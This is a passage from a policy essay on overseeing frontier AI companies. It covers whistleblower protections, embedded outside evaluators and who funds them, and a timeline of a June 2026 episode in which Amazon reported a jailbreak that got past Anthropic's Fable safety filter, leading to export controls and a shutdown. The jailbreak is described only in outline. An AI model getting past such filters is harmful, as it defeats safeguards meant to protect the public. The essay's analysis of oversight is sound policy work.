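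OpenAI has a legitimate interest in this dispute, because a company can't find out whether its secrets have leaked if the messages delete themselves. But employees have less need for self-deleting chats if they have a safe way to reach the government.

California's SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage the gravest risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. It doesn't cover most other employees, and it would not clearly protect a conversation with an outside researcher. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would extend protection nationwide to AI workers who report dangers to regulators or Congress.

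Even a well-protected employee can't correct a briefing without knowing what the executive said in it. A written note would help here too, if the company had to show it to the staff who ran the tests. An engineer who read that "monitoring worked as intended" could then tell CAISI if it hadn't.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) conceded that however long Anthropic's published risk reports become, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) read this as an admission that a long report can still be incomplete. Amodei's remedy was to let outside evaluators work inside the company with much the same access as employees.

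The first embedded evaluators, six from METR, arrived at Anthropic in October. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a second arrangement, in which Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Embedded evaluators can watch a model during training, follow the decisions about its release, question employees and report incidents. In November Amodei proposed making them part of federal law, along with required risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself.

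The Hugging Face breach shows why access during development matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders cannot learn about those from a copy of the model.

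Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would suit private briefings well. If an executive told Bessent that a new model could not reach the internet during training, an evaluator inside the company could check the claim against the settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a broader case for the same approach, pointing out that auditors in other industries examine confidential information and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

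The main weakness is the source of funding. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Yet Anthropic is paying its evaluator, Accenture, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Anthropic itself said that pooled or government money would be better. It also acknowledged that no standards exist for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. An evaluator who finds something serious may therefore have to decide at that moment whether to tell the company's board, CAISI or the public.

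Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected to letting the industry police itself at all, and noted that Amodei was calling for restraint while his company was winning the race. The White House accord that six companies signed in September does little to answer his objection. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

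Companies can also deliver less than they voluntarily promise. Altman pledged on September 12 to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the pledge. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he called even the standard Anthropic hopes to raise the industry to "woefully inadequate", though he agreed with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stronger laws and that companies should remain liable for harm.

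Nuclear regulation offers a way around the problem of money. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long stationed its own inspectors at every operating power plant and limited how long each can stay, so that they don't get too close to the staff. The industry covers much of the cost through fees, but the inspectors work for the government. A similar inspector at OpenAI could have told Kratsios about the June alerts without waiting for the company to mention them. The inspector would still report to an agency whose leaders the president chooses, so private evaluators with a right to publish would still be a useful second source.

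### The June 11 call under the six rules

Jassy's warning about Fable is a good test because the published accounts give times for most of what followed. Under the table's assumptions, the note is due the same day, Anthropic has one business day to reply, Congress gets notice within a week, and publication follows Project Zero's timetable.

| Time | What happened | What the rules would have added |
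|---|---|---|
| Thursday, June 11 | Jassy tells White House officials and then Bessent about the jailbreak | Amazon sends its prompts and Fable's answers to CAISI |
| Thursday, midnight | No known record of the call | Amazon's note is due, including its stake in Anthropic; Anthropic gets a copy |
| Friday morning | At least five other companies have called; officials meet | Notes from the other callers start to arrive; CAISI tries Amazon's prompts on Fable and rival models |
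| Friday, about 1 p.m. | Anthropic hears of a "national security threat" and, by its account, gets 90 minutes | Anthropic has already had the accusation for 13 hours |
| Friday afternoon | Amodei argues with officials on three calls | The calls still happen, but everyone has the same text and perhaps CAISI's first results |
| Friday, 5:21 p.m. | The export control letter arrives | Officials can still send it, but it lapses unless they answer Anthropic's reply |
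| Friday, 10 p.m. | Fable and Mythos 5 are offline | Probably the same |
| Friday, midnight | Nothing is due | Anthropic's written reply is due |
| Thursday, June 18 | Four House members send Lutnick 12 questions | Committee leaders have the notes or are about to get them |
| July 31 | Nothing is due | Amazon's finding is due for publication, 30 days after Fable returned with a new filter |
| Autumn | Nothing is due | The call appears in a public log |

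Under the FCC's ordinary rule, Amazon would have had until the end of Monday, June 15, to file its note, when the models would already have been offline for three days. An AI rule should require the note by the end of the day or before officials act on the warning, whichever comes first.

The other companies' notes might have mattered most, because they would have shown whether anyone besides Amazon had tested Fable or the callers were only repeating Amazon's finding. Amazon's note would have shown whether Jassy was worried about one model or all of them.

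CAISI could probably have run Amazon's prompts on other models by Friday afternoon. If Anthropic's later tests were right, officials would have seen GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model find the same flaws before Lutnick sent his letter. They might then have asked Anthropic to fix its filter while Fable stayed online.

But they might have sent the letter anyway. Their larger fear was that someone would extend the bypass to reach Mythos's full abilities, and testers could not have ruled that out in an afternoon. The NSA had reportedly wanted export controls before Fable's launch, and none of the six rules would have removed the Commerce Department's power to impose them. A note would not have repaired the relationship either. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the shutdown by moving to fix the problem or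 pause access. A written reply that called the jailbreak narrow and minor could have irritated the same officials as much as Amodei's phone calls did.

The rules would more likely have shortened the shutdown than prevented it. A source told Axios that the dispute took up scores of meetings and involved far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. In the later talks, Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder with technical expertise, and government specialists went line by line through how the models behave under stress. If CAISI had already had Amazon's evidence, that conversation could have started on Friday, June 12, although Anthropic would still have needed time to train the new filter.
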